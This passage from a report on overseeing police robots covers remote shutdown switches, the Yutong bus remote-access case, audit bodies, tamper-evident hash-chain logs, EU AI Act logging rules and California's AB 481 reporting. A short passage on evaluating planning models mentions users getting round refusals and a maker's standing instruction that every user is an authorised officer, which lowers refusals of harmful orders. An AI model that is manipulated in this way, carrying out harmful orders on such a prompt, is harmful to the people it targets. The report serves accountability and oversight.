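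With an expiring permission, two holders would have to sign each renewal, so a holder who didn't respond would have the same effect as one who voted to stop. If each holder were available 90 per cent of the time, a renewal attempt would fail about 3 per cent of the time. One failure would hardly matter for a seven-day permission renewed daily, because the robot would have several more chances to renew before it expired. Stolen keys would also have a different effect, since a thief could use them to keep a revoked robot running. If an attacker destroyed the keys, every machine that depended on them would eventually stop for good, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

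### Chinese-made buses in Europe

A remote switch can itself be dangerous, because a hacker, a foreign government or the maker could use it to stop machines that people depend on. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses for this risk in 2025. The Chinese company Yutong, which made one of them, could update the bus's software over a mobile connection that reached the battery and power controls. Ruter concluded in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive remote updates.

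Yutong denied that anyone could remotely control the buses from China, or manipulate their steering, brakes or acceleration through software, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). The second denial doesn't cover the battery and power supply, which were Ruter's concern. Nobody is known to have shut down a bus this way. The Danish operator Movia told AP that the researchers had described the weakness as a problem for all vehicles with such electronics, not just Chinese ones.

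Ruter did not need to take its buses off the road. They had only one connection to the outside world, so they were easy to isolate, and by June 2026 the company could monitor and delay incoming signals, according to Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*. England has about 600 Yutong buses, and the government says garages install their updates by hand (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026)). A review for Movia by the accounting firm EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk, but it relied on questionnaires and documents and tested no buses (EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*).

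In its consultation paper *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would directly attack their own country's brands. It is more worried about dependence, and estimates that buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation could make up about 60 per cent of the fleet by 2033. One attack on a large supplier could then disable much of the fleet when the country needed buses for an evacuation. The ministry proposes advising counties to buy from several makers and countries.

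### Is a remote switch worth the risk?

The simplest way to avoid the danger is to leave out the remote switch. That may be right for an inspection robot that stays inside one factory, where it would be hard to steal and staff can reach its stop button. The risk of including a switch is easier to justify for a police robot that can pin someone down or a drone that can carry a bomb.

Even without a shutdown switch, a maker that can update a robot's software may be able to disable it. The Norwegian ministry adds that a supplier could halt buses by withholding parts or servicing. For a connected robot, the practical choice may be between a switch with published rules and an update channel that could be used to disable the robot without any.

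Engineers can limit the damage a stolen switch could do. The command could allow only a controlled stop, so an attacker could not use it to steer the robot or fire a weapon. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If the roughly 2,000 Spot robots in service were divided among 20 sets of keys, the theft of one set would expose about 100 robots. Buying from several makers spreads the risk further but costs more. Movia estimated that choosing European-made buses over Chinese ones would add 13 million to 26 million Danish kroner a year.

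Ruter's way of delaying signals is harder to copy. It works well against a hostile maker, but a police department that can delay a maker's messages can also delay a judge's off command. Delays also offer no protection when robots need permission that expires, because a foreign company or government could stop the robots by not renewing it. For robots that a city depends on, the renewal keys should therefore stay in the country where the robots are used, held by at least two bodies that do not answer to the police.

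Local control fails when the government itself is behind the misuse. A foreign supplier may then be the only holder willing to act, as Microsoft was. Microsoft's power over the Israeli unit was much like the power Norwegians fear Yutong has over their buses, since in both cases a foreign company could cut off a public service or agency. The main difference is that Microsoft had published terms forbidding mass surveillance, gave a reason, discussed the decision with the customer and left unrelated services running. A secret command to disable Oslo's buses would have none of these safeguards.

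Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified when the system could restart. A law could require the holder of a robot's shutdown control to give written reasons within a day of using it, and to restore the robot after a week unless a court extended the shutdown. The police could then recover a wrongly disabled robot, but they could not overrule the holder at the time of the shutdown.

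## Audits, logs and public reports

A judge deciding whether to return a disabled robot to police needs to know what the robot did and who instructed it. A jury hearing a claim from someone the robot injured and a council deciding whether police should keep it need the same information. All three depend on records and on auditors who can check those records.

### What an auditor can look at

An auditor can examine how the maker built the machine, how its owner has now set it up, or what people have done with it. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. The Hyannis mission, for example, left Spot's hardware and software unchanged.

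| Examiner | What they can best examine | Access | What they can order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The machine as built, and its present set-up if it reports back | All design files, but rarely the owner's orders | An update or recall, or an end to sales and support |
| Outside assessor | The machine as built | Whatever the maker supplies | Nothing, but can withhold a certificate |
| Product regulator | The machine as built, and sometimes its present set-up | Documents and source code on request | Repairs, a recall or a ban on sales |
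| Inspector general | What people did | The agency's staff and records, if it cooperates | Usually nothing beyond recommendations |
| Elected body | What people did | The agency's reports and its answers to questions | New rules, budget cuts or an end to approval |
| Court | Any of these, but only for the case before it | Whatever it makes the parties produce | Compensation, a ban on some conduct, or a sentence |
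| Journalists | Mostly what people did | Public records, leaks and witnesses | Nothing |

Outsiders pay least attention to how a robot is currently equipped and programmed. A conformity assessment covers the design before sale, and police reports cover use, but often nobody outside the police department checks a robot after officers add a payload or a program. An inspector could compare the installed software with the maker's signed release, list the approved payloads and the people with administrator rights, weigh the robot and look for new brackets. Unannounced visits would work better than appointments, because an owner can quickly remove a rifle before a scheduled inspection.

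### What a robot should record

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could work out why the robot had hurt someone. Winfield and other colleagues later drafted an open standard for such recorders in social robots, which are built to interact with people.

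The ethical black box is designed mainly for accidents, where the puzzle is why the robot behaved as it did. After a conversion, the robot has usually done what somebody wanted, so the log also has to identify the people and their reasons. A useful log for a police robot might contain these entries:

| Entry | Invented example | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 14:06:10, walk to the bedroom door | Whether the robot followed an order or chose its own action |
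| Operator | Officer 12, signed in with a personal card | Who was at the controls |
| Purpose and approval | Search for an armed man, approved by a named captain | Whether officers kept to the approved task |
| Payload | Unregistered load, about 1.4 kg | Whether someone had added equipment |
| Software version | Maker's release 5.1, plus a face-matching program | Whether an earlier audit still applies |
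| Force | 14:09:02, gas released | What the robot did to someone, and when |
| Stop | 14:09:05, Officer 30 pressed stop; motion ended a second later | Whether anyone tried to halt the robot, and whether it worked |

The purpose entry records why an officer used the system, which a record of movements doesn't show. An officer could enter a false purpose, but would have to do so before knowing how the incident would end.

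Los Angeles police have come fairly close to keeping this kind of record on paper. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Inspection for 2024* (2025) describes all four deployments of the department's robot dog in the year to June 2025, with the reason for each and the commanders who approved it. In December 2024, commanders approved sending the robot after a man wanted for an assault with a sword. Officers then found signs that he had climbed into a neighbour's flat, so they sent the robot there. The report mentions no new approval for this search, a detail that a count of deployments alone would have left out.

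In February 2025, a man with a pistol came out of a shed while the robot was watching, and it kept him in view until he fled. The operator's body camera captured the incident, but he did not record it through the robot. If the robot's recorder started automatically with its motors, officers would not have to remember to switch it on.

### Detecting changes to a log

A department that keeps its own log could edit it after a bad incident. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any input into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the input should give a different one. The code for each log entry also depends on the code before it:

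h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th entry, h(i) is the code stored with it, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. In a toy example, each entry is a number, h(0) = 0, and H adds the previous code to the entry, squares the sum and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. If the first entry's code is 144 and the second entry is 45, the second entry's code is the remainder of (144 + 45)² = 35,721, which is 826.

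| Entry | Its number | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Officer 12 signs in | 12 | 144 | 144 |
| 2. Gas canister attached, edited to "camera attached" | 45, edited to 46 | 826 | 208 |
| 3. Stop button pressed | 90 | 579 | 71 |

Changing the second entry also changes the third code, even if the third entry stays the same. With this toy function, anyone could find two entries with the same code using a little arithmetic. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

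The chain gives little protection if the department holds the only copy. An officer who edits the second entry can recalculate the later codes, and the forged log will be consistent. But if a civilian oversight board already has the original final code, 579, it will notice that the forged log ends in 71. The board would also notice if someone deleted the last entry, because the log would then end in 826.

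A robot could send its latest code to the board every minute, so a forger could rewrite only what had happened since the last transmission without being detected. That period would be longer in a basement with no signal. The codes need not reveal anything about the operation if each entry includes some random characters, which stop anyone from guessing likely entries and checking them against the codes.

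A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the robot never recorded. Firing a clamped-on rifle with its own trigger may create no entry, and someone who controls the recorder can add false entries, which the chain will also preserve. Regular "still running" entries would at least reveal that someone had unplugged the recorder. To find other omissions, an auditor would have to compare the log with body-camera footage, radio traffic and witness accounts.

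### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement starts in December 2027 for listed uses such as police face matching. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the systems work.

The act's most specific logging rules are for systems that identify people at a distance. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the images or other input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. They need not include input that produced no match. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but an auditor might learn whom a robot had matched without learning how many people it had scanned.

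Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Many investigations take longer, as the one in Dallas did. Logs can show where people went and whom they met, so privacy is a better reason to delete them early than storage space. Ten entries a second, at 500 bytes each, would take up only 36 megabytes in a two-hour mission, although video would need far more. Police could delete routine logs after six months but keep those from any incident that involved force, an injury or a complaint.

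None of this applies to systems outside the high-risk category, which may include a robot that follows people by their clothing.

### Inspecting the model inside a robot

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. It can demand documents from a model's provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model. It can require access through the model's programming interface or to its source code, and appoint independent experts. Afterwards, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

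For a robot that uses such a model to plan its actions, an evaluation could show how readily the model turns a harmful order into a plan and how easily users get round its refusals. But tests of the model alone might miss the effect of changes made by the robot maker. Suppose the model refuses 98 out of 100 test orders to trap someone in a room. It might refuse far fewer if the robot maker added a standing instruction that every user is an authorised police officer. Tests of the model alone also would not show whether the robot carries a weapon, whether its emergency stop works or what police have told it to do.

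An order to withdraw the model would also affect robots unevenly. A robot that relies on the provider's cloud service could lose its planner the same day, while a robot with a downloaded copy could keep using it.

### California's annual reports

California offers the best test of public reporting, because AB 481 requires police to publish a report every year on the equipment for which they needed approval. For each type, including robots and drones, the report must contain:

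- a summary of how police used it and why;
- any complaints;
- the results of internal audits, any breaches of policy and the response;
- the annual cost and the source of the money;
- the number police have, and the number they want to buy in the coming year.

Police must hold a public meeting within 30 days of publishing the report. The council or other governing body then bases its yearly review on the report.

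San Francisco's first report appeared on 11 June 2024, about five months late. The supervisors had approved the city's policy in December 2022, after the argument over killer robots, and the report was due by January 2024. In May 2024 Dean Preston, a supervisor who had opposed those robots, sent the police a formal inquiry. He complained that they had ignored repeated requests for a date, according to 48 Hills' *SF cops haven't disclosed the latest in military gear*.

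In answer to Preston's questions, the police also said in July that they had acquired six drones on 1 May. Tu (2024) points out in *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones* that the police had skipped the approval process. A report published on time might have given some warning, because it should have listed planned purchases. But Preston, an elected official with the right to demand answers, learned of the drones sooner than he would have from the next annual report.

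### How many departments comply

Tu works for the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against the militarisation of police. AFSC has also made the broadest check of compliance. For *Review of AB 481 noncompliance and inaccessibility issues*, Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026) searched the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments in February and March 2026. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments, about one in five of the 108 agencies, had posted a policy and every annual report since 2022. A footnote lists nine such sheriffs, but the review elsewhere lists two of them, Kern and Monterey, as missing documents.

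At least six sheriffs and six police departments had posted no report on their use of the equipment. Others had deleted old reports, although the law requires them to stay online as long as police have the equipment.

This count of web pages comes from a group that wants tighter limits on police, and it could miss reports that departments sent to their councils but never posted. It may also make some departments look more compliant than they are. The 16 include Carlsbad's police, though Lindsay-Poland and Tu found that one of the department's "annual reports" was just an inventory. Santa Ana's police are also included, though a commander there admitted at a public meeting attended by about ten people that the department had not complied for two years. He said it was now trying to fix the problem, according to LAist.

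### What the reports omit

The most important gap is that AB 481 does not define "use". According to the ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025), some departments count a rifle as used only when an officer fires it. San Diego's police separately count the times officers displayed a gun and the times they pointed one at someone. Reports on robots could similarly have separate counts for watching a person, blocking their way, touching them and releasing a payload. A single total would not distinguish the Hyannis standoff from using a robot to look under a parked car.

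The Los Angeles police left the number of deployments out of their report for 2022 because the city's lawyers advised that the "summary" required by law did not need a count. A council committee had to ask for the figures. The LAPD replied in its *Response to the Supplemental Information Request to the 2022 Annual Equipment Report* (2024), where it also admitted that it had overstated costs and listed two robots it had not used for years.

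Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *2025 Annual Military Equipment Report* (2026) is even less informative about ground robots. It lists 14, including a Spot and two that can deliver chemical agents, but gives no information on how deputies used any of them. The report does summarise drone flights and the use of projectiles and chemical agents to disperse crowds, but the department says fuller data must wait until it has finished introducing a new tracking system. On an undated page of its website, *AB 481*, the department had promised updated reports by late 2025. The report puts the cost of the Spot at $8,000, but prices start at about $100,000, so either the figure is wrong or it leaves out most of the cost.

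The sheriff's report records no complaints, policy violations or internal audits. With no audits, and no data on how deputies used the ground robots, the lack of known violations is weak evidence that they followed the rules for those machines.

### Has a report ever cost police a robot?

No AB 481 report is publicly known to have led a council to take a robot, or any other equipment, away from police. The city of Davis voted to return an armoured vehicle, but in 2014, seven years before the law (NBC Bay Area, *Davis Votes to Return Armored Vehicle*). In October 2025 a California police department withdrew a proposal for drones, according to DroneXL (2025), but it did not yet own them.

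Councils may run out of time to vote on a report. In Richmond in 2026, councillors spent more than two hours on a report that counted 166 uses of equipment in 2025 and no complaints or violations. They had no time left to vote, and a motion to continue the following week failed (Grandview Independent, 2026). The count included 104 drone uses but left out 766 flights in a separate drone programme.

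The reports have had more effect on public debate. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes how disclosures under the law, along with privacy lawsuits, have turned routine hearings into disputes over police drones. Residents need to know about a drone before they can object to it, and these disputes may discourage some purchases before they reach a vote. Journalists have also forced some disclosures. California colleges revealed what their campus police owned after an investigation by CalMatters (2026), which has since published a guide for student reporters who want to check their own campuses.

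The main weakness of AB-481 is enforcement. Lindsay-Poland and Tu asked the state's Department of Justice to step in, and a critic quoted by San Francisco Attorney Magazine said "there is no enforcement of AB-481." A council can already refuse to renew a policy when the report is incomplete. If the law instead suspended approval automatically until police published a complete report, police could no longer carry on simply because the council did nothing.

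### Who chooses the auditor

The SWAT team that operates the Los Angeles robot dog also evaluated it. The team concluded that its tracking system "proved to be effective" and that all four deployments followed the rules, despite the missing recording. These conclusions may well be right, but they were not independent. The police commission, a civilian board, approved the team's report.

A separate audit unit inside the same department is more independent. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (2023) published an audit of its drones by its own audit bureau, which followed government auditing standards. The bureau's staff still answer to the sheriff, who can decide not to commission another audit.

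Two city auditors outside the police reached different conclusions about AB 481. The Sacramento police asked for an audit after finding mistakes in their inventory. Their first count had missed two types of drone, and later counts kept turning up other equipment. The Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Sacramento Police Department's Military Equipment Use Policy and Inventory Practices* (2025) found that the department complied with the law but predicted that the department would probably find more unlisted items. The auditors tried to match 46 types of equipment to invoices and learned that the city's system keeps purchase records for only five years.

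The Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit*, by contrast, found that the city's police were not fully complying, because they did not track equipment well or detail when, why and how officers had used it. Yet Los Angeles is one of the 16 departments that AFSC credits with posting every document. The disagreement is partly about which standard to apply. Sacramento's auditors noted that the law does not specify how much evidence a council needs before it approves a policy, so an auditor can reasonably check either whether the required documents exist or whether they are useful.

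Neither auditor had the power to issue orders. When the next Los Angeles report also fell short, the controller, Kenneth Mejia, could only urge the council to reject the department's next policy (Davis Vanguard, *LA Police Not Complying with Military Equipment State Law, Official Charges*).

Independent auditors are also of limited use without access to records. L.A. Taco reports that the controller's office had to buy several years of flight data from a private company for its audit of police helicopters, because the police apparently kept none. The county's inspector general accused a former sheriff, Alex Villanueva, of obstructing oversight (LAist's *How Is LA's Sheriff Handling Oversight?*). An auditor of robots would therefore need a legal right to the logs, and preferably a live copy of their hash codes, before anything goes wrong.

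### Secrecy

Police have some good reasons to withhold details. A barricaded gunman could use published details of a robot's blind spots or the range of its gas canisters. Sacramento's police blacked out such ranges in their manual on chemical agents, but the city's auditors found that other departments publish their equipment's effective range, which suggests that at least some of the secrecy was unnecessary.

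The AI Act gives supervisors more information than it gives the public. Police will register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU's database that is closed to the public. They must also send supervisory authorities annual reports on face matching from recorded images, but may leave out sensitive operational details. The public therefore has to rely on the regulator to notice problems and act on them.

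Military audits are harder to check from outside. States don't have to publish their weapons reviews, and much of the evidence about a robot's use in combat is likely to be classified. American law lets the defence secretary block an audit by the department's own inspector general to protect national security, although Congress must be notified. A supplier may know no more than the public, as in Anthropic's case.

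Hash codes could help here, because an inspector can hold them without reading the log. A court or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could open the log ten years later and use the codes to check that nobody had rewritten it. For police, a public report could give the numbers of deployments, approvals and injuries soon after each quarter ends, while the auditor sees the full video and tactical plans.

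### After the next update

An audit describes a machine as it was when tested. Suppose a robot receives new software every two weeks, and an auditor spends six weeks testing it and six more writing the report. When the report is published, the robot's software is six versions newer than the version tested. The findings may still hold if the updates only fixed the battery display, but not if one of them enabled the robot to follow people.

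An audit should identify the exact software it covers by its hash, and list the payloads and settings present during the audit. Anyone with access to the robot's log could then check whether the result still applied. Changes to how the robot stops, how fast it moves, whom it tracks or which payloads it accepts should trigger new tests of those functions. The maker could run most of these tests automatically, as long as the auditor chose some of them and kept those secret so that nobody could tune the software to pass.

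A robot that relies on a cloud-based AI model can start behaving differently without receiving an update, because the supplier can replace the model remotely. The robot's log would show the same software as before. A police department could require the supplier to record the model's version with every answer and to give notice before changing it. After a change, officers could still drive the robot manually until someone had repeated the tests.
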